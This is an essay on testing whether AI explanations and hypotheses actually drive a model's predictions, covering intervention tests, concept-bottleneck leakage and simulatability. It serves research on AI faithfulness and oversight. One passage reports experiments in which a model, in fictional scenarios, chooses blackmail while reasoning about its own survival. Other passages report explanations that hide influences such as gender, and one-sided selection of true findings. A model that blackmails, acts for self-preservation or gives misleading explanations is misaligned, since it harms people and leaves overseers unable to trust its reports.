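The test depends on how freely researchers can match parts of the network to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, with no limits on the matching and under mild conditions, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any deep neural network. In its experiments, algorithms scored almost perfectly on interchange interventions even in networks with random weights. With a sufficiently flexible matching, researchers could therefore find the receptor theory in a network that contains no information about medicine. Restricting the matching to linear maps helps if the network stores the relevant concepts in a linear form,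 but researchers may not know whether it does.

This problem is most serious for direct answers, where any trace of the receptor theory is inside the network and people would have to find it before changing it. In answers through hypotheses, the theory is an explicit input, so they can change it directly.

Even a full list of causes wouldn't settle what to tell the user. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) bases its definition on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Under this definition, a good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes about each fact. Both the hospital and the fact that the drug blocks the receptor are causes of the prediction. A doctor who is already sure about the receptor may not know that the hospital matters, so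 the explanation should mention the hospital.

### Where justifications fall short

New information can't make a valid proof invalid, but it can change how probable a conclusion is. Suppose we give a patient a 0.8 chance of recovery because a drug blocks a certain receptor. Learning that the patient is at a good hospital raises this to 0.95, and learning that the hospital is a weaker one lowers it to 0.65. The claim about the receptor is true in all three cases. Someone could therefore check every claim in a justification, find no mistakes, and still have the wrong probability because the justification left something out.

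Outcomes can show whether the predicted probabilities are right, but only over many cases. If patients given a 0.75 chance of recovery have a true recovery rate of 75%, the share who recover in a group of 300 will typically differ from 75% by about 2.5 percentage points, so 300 patients are barely enough to tell 0.75 from 0.70. Outcomes also test only the network's accuracy, not the reasons it gave.

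Someone can also choose true statements to favour one side. Suppose five of ten independent findings about the drug are twice as probable if it blocks the receptor, and the other five are twice as probable if it doesn't. They cancel out, so a doctor who started with a probability of 0.5 that the drug blocks the receptor should stay there. If the Explainer mentions only three of the favourable findings, a verifier that checked each one would confirm all three, but the odds would become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 and the doctor's probability would rise to 0.89.

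If the doctor knew that the Explainer always picked the three most favourable findings, seeing them would be much weaker evidence. This is a serious problem for the claim that origins don't matter. We can ignore where a proof came from because it contains everything needed to establish its conclusion, but with a partial case we need to know the origin to judge what might be missing.

LawZero's design offers some protection, since the Predictor reads the full context as well as the Explainer's statements. If all ten findings are in that context, the Predictor can still return the right number. The doctor, who sees only the chosen statements, would still get a one-sided account of that number. One remedy would be for a second Explainer to argue the opposite case. Fornasiere and colleagues cite research on AI debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a judge.

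A justification for one answer is also of little help in predicting how the system will answer the next question. Suppose the system returns 0.75 for a patient at a good hospital and gives the receptor theory as its reason. The doctor would expect about the same answer for a similar patient at a weaker hospital, but the system returns 0.45. The theory may well be true of the drug, but it predicts the system's answers poorly.

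*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) suggests that making explanations more convincing can make them less faithful. Language models explained their decisions by proposing edits to the input that would change those decisions. Larger models were better at finding edits that worked, and their edits increasingly targeted the evidence that people considered important. When prompts guided the models with rationales, however, the edits became smaller and closer to human reasoning but changed the models' decisions less reliably, so a reader judging by plausibility would have preferred the less faithful explanations.

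### Which standard each use needs

A good justification is enough to check a single claim, such as a mathematical conjecture or whether a drug blocks a receptor. Requiring the justification to also be what led to the claim would mean rejecting sound proofs because of how somebody found them. If the claim is a probability, the justification also has to include the evidence on the other side, and the user needs some assurance that it does.

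To forecast how the system will behave in new cases, users generally need the causal standard. The exception is when the network is accurate, because a true theory can then forecast its predictions without influencing them. If the drug works equally well in children, both the receptor theory and a well-trained network will predict this. But their predictions can differ when the network is wrong, and a hospital would most want to foresee those errors before using the system on children. To forecast them, the theory has to describe what drives the network's answers.

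Detecting a hidden influence requires a complete account of what affected the prediction, which neither standard guarantees. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer imagined a demon that leaves people's beliefs true and their reasons adequate but makes the beliefs rest on other, bad reasons. Checking the stated justifications would reveal nothing wrong. Showing that a stated theory is a cause is not enough either because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation can include steps that affect an answer and omit others that also affect it.

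In the drug example, the doctor can't rely on a mismatch between the prediction and the theories to reveal the hospital's effect, because the stated chances of recovery may already include it. The doctor has to change a fact that the theories don't mention. If the doctor replaces the good hospital's name with a weaker one's and leaves the rest of the record alone, the theories imply that the prediction should stay the same, but it drops by 0.30.

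## Does the prediction change when the hypothesis is changed?

If a stated hypothesis helps to produce a prediction, replacing the hypothesis should change the prediction by about as much as the replacement implies. In an intervention test of this, the experimenter records the prediction, replaces the hypothesis without changing the rest of the input, and compares the shift in the prediction with the implied shift.

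The hypothesis can be replaced with its negation, a rival theory, irrelevant text of the same length, or nothing. In the drug example, the two theories together give a 0.60 chance of recovery. The rival is a new theory that the drug works by reducing inflammation, under which 70% of patients recover. The table shows what each replacement implies.

| What takes the place of theory A | Implied chance of recovery | Implied shift from 0.60 |
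|---|---|---|
| "The drug does not block the receptor" | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| "The drug works by reducing inflammation" | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 0.60 | 0 |

Suppose the network first returns 0.75 and then, when the experimenter declares theory A false, returns 0.70. Its share of the implied shift is

(0.75 − 0.70) / (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.05 / 0.30 = 1/6

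Theory A therefore has some influence on this network, but much less than a reader would assume.

If a good hospital adds the same 0.15 before and after the change, it doesn't affect this calculation, so even a full shift wouldn't reveal the hospital's influence.

The experimenter also needs a question that the hypothesis doesn't affect. For example, a patient who never took the drug should have the same chance of recovery whether or not the drug blocks the receptor. If declaring theory A false also lowers the network's predicted chance for that patient, the network may just be reacting to the statement's negative tone.

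The experimenter has to get the implied shift from a source other than the answers under test. If the 0.30 comes from asking the network for the chance of recovery when theory A is false, the network's answers will match perfectly because they are being compared with themselves. The trial data would be a better source. If the hypothesis is written as a program, the experimenter can run it instead.

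Combining the network's answers to several separate questions is also risky. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster that puts the chance of a candidate winning by at least 1% at 0.40 and by at least 5% at 0.50, which is impossible. It describes such inconsistency as normal for language models that answer each question separately. An implied shift calculated from these answers could be wrong before the test begins.

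### Proposing a rule and applying it

A network might fail the test because it ignores the hypothesis or because it applies the hypothesis incorrectly. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study, shows how large the second problem can be. The researchers gave GPT-4 a few examples of a hidden rule and asked it to state the rule. A conventional program applied each proposed rule to the examples, and GPT-4 then revised the best rule based on the examples it got wrong.

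One set of puzzles, MiniSCAN, involved translating made-up words into sequences of colours. When a program applied GPT-4's final rules to ten new examples per puzzle, it got all ten right in 85% of the puzzles. When GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, that figure fell to almost zero. The drop was smaller where the rules were simpler. In puzzles about which objects switch on a machine, Claude 2's success rate fell from 55% when a program applied its rules to 43% when the model applied them itself.

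Qiu and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict the answers directly, without stating a rule. In MiniSCAN, it got 61.7% of the new examples right but never all ten in a puzzle. If it had found the right rule in 62% of the puzzles and applied it perfectly, it would have had the same score on individual examples but solved 62% of the puzzles. Its correct answers therefore didn't come from consistently applying a correct rule.

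On a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 got 33.1% of examples right when it predicted the answers directly and 18.7% when its stated rules were run as code. It may have recognized patterns that it couldn't put into words. But it also had to translate the rules into code, and errors in translation could explain some of the gap.

These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better on the same puzzles. It is still worth checking that a network can apply a hypothesis before testing whether it does. The experimenter could state theory A, say that 80% of patients recover if it is true and 30% if it is false, and ask for the chance of recovery in each case. If the network can't do this, a shift of one sixth is weak evidence about whether it uses its own theories.

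### Theories in a language model's prompt

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that more closely resembles a scientist AI. One language model writes theories about a simple text game, and a second model, given those theories in its prompt, predicts what will happen next. In the game, water makes seeds grow, a small herbivore needs one grown plant, and a big herbivore needs two. A separate agent explores the game to find events that the second model predicts badly, and the first model revises the theories to explain them.

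The "nothing" version of the intervention test compares predictions made with and without the theories. The table shows how often the model ranked the correct outcome among its three most probable, averaged over eight runs. "Matched data" means that the theories came from events in the same proportions as the test cases. "Explored data" means that they came from an agent that received a reward for finding surprising events.

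| Event to predict | Test cases | No theories | Theories from matched data | Theories from explored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving onto an object | 120 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Picking up one object | 20 | 100% | 94% | 67% |
| Holding two objects | 7 | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Growing a plant | 12 | 0% | 94% | 74% |
| Growing a small herbivore | 6 | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| Growing a big herbivore | 3 | 0% | 46% | 29% |

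The theories clearly affected the predictions. They made it possible to predict that a watered seed grows, and they made some other predictions worse. The figures for herbivores are rough because they come from few cases.

It is less clear that the content of the theories caused the improvement. In the plant-growing example that Levy and colleagues examined, adding theories raised the probability of every possible next sentence, including the wrong ones, though the right one remained the most likely. Many of the theories included examples of events from the game, so they may have partly taught the model how the game's sentences are worded. When the researchers changed the wording but kept the rules, the theories no longer helped the model predict growing events, and its accuracy on them fell back to zero. A theory such as "water makes seeds grow" should still help after that change if the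 model is using its content. Testing a false theory in the same format, such as "water kills seeds", would separate the effect of content from that of wording, because it teaches the same wording but implies a different outcome.

The system also chose its theories by how much they raised the probability of what the agent had observed, so we should expect them to have some effect on the predictions. Levy and colleagues say they wanted theories that improve prediction, which need not be correct. A scientist AI that selected its theories this way could pass the intervention test with false theories.

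### Swapping the reasons behind a verdict or forecast

Other researchers have replaced a model's reasons with different ones. The clearest result comes from *Seeing the Edit* (2026), which studied two models that judge whether someone has edited a photograph. Each model writes its reasoning and then a verdict. The experiment gave the models reasoning they had written about other photographs and measured the probability of the verdict "edited".

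When given reasoning from an authentic photograph, both models classified all 3,900 images as authentic. When given reasoning from an edited one, the first model classified every image as edited, and the second did so for 91.0% of the edited images and 87.8% of the authentic ones. The image hardly affected the verdicts, which do depend on the stated reasons, in the sense that LawZero wants. However, reasoning about an edited photograph may nearly contain the verdict, in which case the last step only copies a conclusion, as with "the patient gets well again".

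An argument for an answer can make that answer seem less plausible. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) added arguments written by language models to common-sense questions and measured how plausible people and models found each answer. When people were given arguments for an answer, they rated it higher if it was implausible but lower if it was highly plausible. An intervention test should therefore record the direction of each change in the prediction as well as its size.

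For forecasts, the closest experiment removes the reasoning altogether. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained to forecast news events. They made a 32-billion-parameter model answer immediately by leaving its reasoning section empty. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer that it most often gave after reasoning. Its confidence hardly changed, and reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases.

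So for most questions the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer. The reasoning may still have contributed when it was present, since the model might do the same work internally when it can't write it out. But a reader who sees a forecast with reasons attached shouldn't assume that the forecast would have been different without them.

Nobody yet seems to have run the whole test on a forecaster, with rival rationales and an independent calculation of how far each should move the probability. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a suitable system, which keeps a written summary of the evidence and a probability, and updates both as it searches for information. An experimenter could reverse one item in the summary and measure how much the probability changes. They would also have to delete the old probability, because otherwise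 the model could copy it.

### Changing the facts and checking the explanation

The experimenter can also change the facts in the question instead of the explanation, which can reveal influences that the explanation omits. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

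To measure this more generally, Matton and colleagues had a language model list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and then rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They gave every concept two scores. Its causal effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the answers after the change and the answers before it:

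effect = Σ_y P(y | changed question) × log[P(y | changed question) / P(y | original question)]

If a concept can change in several ways, its effect is the average over those changes. The second score is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two scores across concepts.

In the drug example, replacing the good hospital with a weaker one lowers the chance of recovery from 0.75 to 0.45. With natural logarithms, the effect is 0.45 × log(0.45/0.75) + 0.55 × log(0.55/0.25), or about 0.20. The explanations never mention the hospital, so its second score is 0. A concept that has a large effect but is never mentioned lowers the correlation.

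On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. GPT-4o's 90% interval, for example, runs from 0.05 to 0.65. In one question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and then refuses food and fluids. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its choice of treatment (0.32), but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

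The method can underestimate the effect of a fact when other facts in the record imply it. If the experimenter deletes the hospital's name but the record still names a surgeon who works there, the network may infer the hospital, and the hospital's effect will look small. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once. The method also checks only whether an explanation mentions a concept, not whether it describes the concept's effect correctly. An explanation that wrongly said the good hospital lowers the chance of recovery would still get credit for mentioning the hospital.

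Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the prompt of a model with 8 billion parameters, then compared the change in its forecast with the change in its reasoning. The two changes were weakly correlated (0.22). The forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it would from one run to the next.

That 23% may be too high because the researchers averaged only three forecasts for each prompt. If a model's stated probability typically varied by 0.1 between runs, two such averages would differ by more than 0.05 about half the time by chance, and nobody should expect the reasoning to explain a random change. The figure may also be too low because their measure compares words and characters, so it can rate two texts as substantially different even when they give the same reasons.

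They also inserted a fake article into 489 questions. The model believed and cited the article in 81.2% of these, and believed it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. The two experiments count cases differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a test that relies on conspicuous planted evidence might overstate faithfulness, because the influences that matter most for a scientist AI are ordinary ones like the hospital.

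Asking a model which factors matter is a poor way to choose which ones to change. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a factual question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They had a model predict the cruxes for 59 college basketball games, then extracted the actual ones from nine forecasts of each game. When they grouped questions with the same meaning, only 13% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Randomly relabelling the questions as predicted or actual gave 39%, so the predicted and actual cruxes were mostly about different things.

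Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally and didn't change any of them, so some cruxes the model failed to predict may hardly affect the forecast. Changing each crux and checking whether the forecast changes could show which ones affect it. Studies that only count what explanations mention have the reverse problem. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which sorted 1,456 rationales for football forecasts by topic, warns that mentioning a factor doesn't establish that it influenced the forecast.

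### Following a hypothesis that someone else supplied

A network's prediction may follow a hypothesis supplied by an experimenter even if the network doesn't use the hypotheses it generates itself. Language models learn to follow instructions, and "assume that the drug does not block the receptor" is close to an instruction. The prediction might therefore drop by the full 0.30 in the experiment, while in normal use the same network might first arrive at 0.75 and then write a hypothesis to fit it.

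To reduce this problem, the experimenter should put the replacement where the system's own hypotheses go, in the same format and without comment. The replacement should be one the system wrote for a different patient. *Seeing the Edit* did this with photographs. The swap then shows that the final step depends on hypotheses like the system's own, but not how the system chose the original one.

Deleting the system's own hypotheses doesn't work well as a test of what they contribute in LawZero's design, because training pushes the direct answer to equal the average over the latent statements. In a well-trained system the two will match, so deleting the statements won't change the prediction, even if it depends heavily on whether each one is true. Declaring a statement false is more informative. Deletion is useful mainly on questions that the network can't answer directly, such as the conjecture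 that needed two lemmas.

The result is also harder to interpret when the replacement looks like somebody's claim, because a sensible reader who sees an unsupported denial of theory A won't become certain that it is false. Suppose such denials are twice as common when the drug doesn't block the receptor as when it does. The denial then lowers the probability of theory A from 0.60 to 0.43, and the chance of recovery from 0.60 to 0.51. A network that makes this change has reasoned correctly, even though its prediction has shifted less than a third as far as it would if theory A were definitely false.

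LawZero distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", which lets the experimenter set the truth value of a latent statement directly. With an ordinary language model, the experimenter should ask for the probability of theory A after the edit. If the model outputs 0.43, the implied chance of recovery is 0.51 rather than 0.30.

### Edits that look out of place

Edited text may be unlike the network's training data, and the edit may then have no effect, or change the output because the text is unusual. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) compared two ways of inserting sentences into a language model's reasoning, in fictional scenarios where the model can blackmail somebody. The sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or took from other contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers also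 had the model continue its own reasoning many times and kept the continuations that expressed the intended thought. These continuations had much larger effects, and for some thoughts they eliminated blackmail.

If a handwritten edit to a hypothesis shifts the prediction only slightly, that is therefore weak evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on the hypothesis. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) similarly found that wrong justifications for probability puzzles misled models more when they came from another model's mistaken answer than when the researchers wrote them. For a scientist AI, the experimenter could sample many hypotheses about the same patient from the Explainer and keep those that deny theory A or support a rival. If the Explainer never generates any, the experimenter has to write them and should trust a null result less.

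An edit can also affect the prediction for reasons unrelated to its meaning, so the protocol includes irrelevant text of the same length. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether giving reasons for a moral judgement makes a model less likely to abandon it when a user disagrees. Across nine models, adding the model's own rationale to its verdict lowered the rate of abandonment by about 3 percentage points. Filler of the same length that claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument produced much of the same reduction. Without the filler for comparison, the argument would have seemed responsible for the whole reduction, when much of it came from the rationale's length and form.

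### When more than one hypothesis is enough

Two wordings of the receptor theory can hide each other's effect on the prediction, and so can two different theories. If blocking the receptor and reducing inflammation are each enough for a 0.80 chance of recovery, the experimenter has to declare both false to bring the prediction down to 0.30.

With ten hypotheses there are 1,023 possible combinations to remove, which is too many for most experiments. It is more practical to group hypotheses that make similar predictions, remove each group as a whole, and then remove all ten hypotheses. The network can also recover a deleted hypothesis from the context. If the patient's record describes how the drug works, for example, the experimenter has to edit the record as well.

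A language model that reasons in text can also write the deleted idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore removed a thought repeatedly until it stopped reappearing before measuring the effect. Statements about the model's own survival stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The different kinds of sentence had looked about equally important before the researchers excluded cases where the idea came back.

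### Direct answers

When a model answers directly, it states no hypothesis that experimenters could replace. They can have it answer the same question by stating hypotheses first and then test that answer, but the result applies only to answers produced that way. They can also change the facts in the question, as Matton and colleagues did. This shows which facts influence a direct answer, but not whether the network represents anything like theory A.

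To test for theory A, they would have to change the network's internal state. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried editing the internal activity of a model that moved through a small grid, where it had to pick up a key to open a door. These edits gave them much less control over the model's next move than transplanting reasoning text from another decision, which the model followed. Yet simple classifiers could read facts from the internal activity, such as whether the model had the key. An internal edit may do nothing because the network doesn't use the information or because the edit missed the part that the network uses.

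*VERS* (2026) had more success by editing a verbal description of a model's internal state. One component describes the state in a sentence, the experimenter edits the sentence, and another component converts the edit into a change in the state. At ordinary points in its reasoning, the model began its next paragraph with doubt 8.8% of the time. An edit that added doubt raised this to 35.1%, while a random change of the same size gave 6.5%, which shows that disturbing the state didn't by itself cause the increase.

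The same method might one day let an experimenter change "the drug blocks the receptor" to "the drug does not block the receptor" in a model's internal state while it answers directly. However, doubt is much simpler to add than a theory about a receptor, and the experimenter would first need evidence that the description of the internal state was faithful.

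## Can the prediction be recovered from the hypothesis alone?

An intervention test on the receptor theory can miss the hospital's effect, but a re-derivation test can catch this kind of omission. The experimenter gives the stated hypothesis to a reader who doesn't have the network's weights, asks the reader for a prediction, and measures how far that prediction is from the network's. The reader can be a person, another AI or, if the hypothesis is code, a computer that runs it.

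In the drug example, a reader who works through theories A and B predicts 0.60 for every patient, while the network predicts 0.75 at good hospitals and 0.45 at weaker ones. If half the patients go to each kind of hospital, the network's average is also 0.60, so comparing averages would suggest that the theories fully explain its predictions. The experimenter has to compare the predictions patient by patient to see that they differ by 0.15 every time.

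A small gap would show that the theories are complete enough for a reader to make the predictions without the network, but not that the network used them.

Some of the gap may also be noise. If a system answers through hypotheses and draws the truth value of the receptor statement ten times, its answer will typically vary by about 0.08 between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. The experimenter should average many runs before attributing a small gap to unstated knowledge.

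### Measuring what the hypothesis leaves out

The remainder is the information that the input carries about the network's output once we know the hypothesis and the values of the variables it names. Let X be the input, Z the hypothesis, V the named variables and Ŷ the network's answer. The remainder is then a conditional mutual information:

I(Ŷ; X | Z, V) = H(Ŷ | Z, V) − H(Ŷ | X, Z, V)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Ŷ should be a yes or no drawn with the network's probability. If Ŷ were the probability itself, a network that switched between 0.601 and 0.599 would have the same remainder, one bit, as one that switched between 0.75 and 0.45.

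In the drug example, the remainder is 0.069 bits per patient, the same amount by which knowing the hospital improved the network's average score.

The reader's average disagreement with the network, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the remainder plus the reader's error in applying the hypothesis. For example, a reader who misapplies the theories and predicts 0.50 for everyone disagrees with the network by 0.098 bits, of which 0.069 is the remainder and 0.029 is the reader's error. So if the reader sees only the hypothesis and the variables it names, the average disagreement is an upper limit on the remainder.

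The remainder can be zero even when the hypothesis is useless to a reader. Suppose a hypothesis names the hospital but wrongly says that patients do worse at good ones. Knowing the hospital still determines the network's probability, so the remainder is zero. Or suppose the Explainer writes "blocks the receptor" for patients at good hospitals and "stops the receptor from working" for the rest. Anyone who knows the code can then tell from the wording which kind of hospital it is. In both cases, an ordinary reader's prediction would still differ from the network's, which is a reason to report the reader's disagreement as well as the remainder.

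### Models that must predict through named concepts

Networks learn hidden codes of this sort. The best evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which have the strict bottleneck that LawZero's design lacks. The first part of such a model scores an input on concepts that people have named, and the second part predicts from those scores alone.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary image classifiers by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match human labels. One model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Another sorted 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

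The experiments compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores produced by the first part, once that part is trained. In joint training, both parts learn together, so the first part's scores can change to improve the final prediction. Using readable concepts seemed to reduce accuracy very little. On the x-rays, the joint model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for the independent model.

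Later work suggested that some of this accuracy comes from extra information in the concept scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. The model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image resembles a 4, which gives clues about which other digit it is. The model was trained sequentially, so the part that scores the concepts had learned them without any exposure to the odd-or-even task.

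Researchers call this leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how joint training can encourage it. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts can't distinguish them. But the first part of the model can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the second part can learn to tell the animals apart by comparing the scores. A person would see two high numbers and think the model had found fur and a tail.

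In the drug example, the network could give the receptor theory a probability of 0.61 for patients at good hospitals and 0.59 for the others. A doctor would treat these as the same, but a final step that received the exact numbers could turn the first into a prediction of 0.75 and the second into a prediction of 0.45.

LawZero's design mostly prevents this, because the final step receives truth values sampled from the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Moving the probability from 0.59 to 0.61 then raises the average prediction by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Havasi and colleagues recommend yes-or-no concepts, which they call "hard" concepts, for the same reason. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one might expect, so a long list of true-or-false statements could still carry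 a code. LawZero's final step doesn't need such a code, though, because it also reads the whole context.

### Measures and remedies

Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score, which is the share of the useful information that the concepts contain:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here y is the outcome, c the concepts and x the input. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the drug blocks the receptor in 60% of patients and a laboratory test shows which ones. The test result gives 0.185 bits of information about recovery. The test result and the hospital together give 0.284 bits, so C is 0.185/0.284, or about 0.65.

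Their remedy for incomplete concepts combines hard concepts with a side channel, a small set of extra yes-or-no variables that the model learns without labels. The user can include the side channel for accuracy or average over it to get a prediction based only on the named concepts. A scientist AI could similarly report two predictions, 0.60 from its stated theories and 0.75 from everything it knows. The doctor would know from the difference that the theories left something out, but not that it was the hospital.

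Another remedy is to penalize leakage during training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each internal score to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. They add a penalty, similar in form to the remainder, on the information a score carries about the input beyond its concept. To measure the effect, they leave some relevant properties off the list of concepts and test how much the scores reduce a classifier's uncertainty about those properties, compared with knowing only the true concepts.

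| Images | Leakage in a concept bottleneck model | Leakage with the strongest penalty | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

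On the first two datasets, the named concepts were nearly useless for identifying an object's shape, and the original models' almost perfect accuracy came from leakage. A person who saw only the concept scores could not have told how the models identified the shapes. On real photographs, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also left much of the leakage in place, including almost all of it on CIFAR-10.

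*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also trains the model to reduce a measure of leakage. It penalizes scores that contain too much information about the outcome, but also scores that contain too little, so that the model doesn't discard the concept itself. Such measures are only estimates. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) validated its measure on synthetic data and found that the measure's stability depends on which classifier is used to estimate it.

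A low leakage score can also mean that the prediction doesn't depend on the stated concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model, and one scored 0.0017, while a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523. The low-scoring model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so it doesn't need a code. The statement about a coin in Oslo would likewise have no leakage. The remainder doesn't have this flaw, because it measures what affects the output rather than what the concept scores contain.

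Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, since real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts for the birds, a model with minimal leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with the same concepts and 500 extra unlabelled units was 73.3% accurate and recognized the concepts about equally well. Its training penalized wrong predictions made when every concept was set to its true value, which encouraged it to keep using the concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five units with the most weight for a species were the same in both models, compared with only 2.0 without the penalty.

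This is good evidence that stated concepts can keep influencing a prediction when other information is available, as the causal standard requires. But nobody could re-derive the more accurate model's answers from its 22 concepts, because its extra accuracy depends on unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a model without leakage would predict less accurately without explaining more. That seems right if users know the explanation is partial, but the doctor who sees 0.75 beside a receptor theory doesn't know this.

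### Predicting a language model from its explanation

Concept bottleneck models use a fixed list of concepts, whereas a scientist AI would write new statements for each question. Tests on language models are closer to the scientist AI's case. Researchers call an explanation simulatable if it helps an observer predict the model's output.

The observer's accuracy is a poor measure by itself. The observer may be able to guess the answer from the question, or the explanation may simply give the answer away, as "the patient gets well again" does. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for both problems. (By leakage they mean that an explanation reveals the answer, not that concept scores carry extra information.) They used a language model as the observer, and measured how much more often it was right with the question and explanation than with the question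 alone. They calculated this gain separately for explanations that give the answer away and for those that don't, then averaged the two:

LAS = ½ × (gain when the explanation reveals the answer + gain when it doesn't)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 22 percentage points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (30 − 10)/2 = 10.

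On common-sense questions, explanations written by people scored 14.7 and those from the best model scored 10.3. Another model scored −7.1, even though the observer predicted its answers correctly 81% of the time when given its explanations. The human explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time, so revealing it isn't a fault in itself. But whether an explanation revealed the answer was also the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers, which suggests that this impresses readers.

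For a scientist AI, a more natural check is whether a reader can use the hypothesis to predict the AI's answers in other cases. "Three quarters of patients like this one recover" reveals the answer for one patient but doesn't help a reader predict the answer for a different one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations this way and called the property counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco don't eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

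Their main measure, precision, is the share of new questions on which the model gives the answer a reader infers from its explanation, excluding questions where the explanation implies no answer. GPT-4's precision on yes-or-no questions was 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. A coin toss would match half the answers, so these figures are not very impressive. Precision also had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how convincing people found the explanations.

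Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers would have done without the explanations, but later studies have made this comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests the same predictor with and without the explanation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase design with both people and language models as readers.

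The results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that every tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictor's errors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a small and a very large Qwen model with five different observers, and found that the observers predicted no better with the models' ordinary explanations than with the transcript alone. Versions with extra training made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour. These claims were often wrong, and they helped the weak observers but misled the strong ones. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of task.

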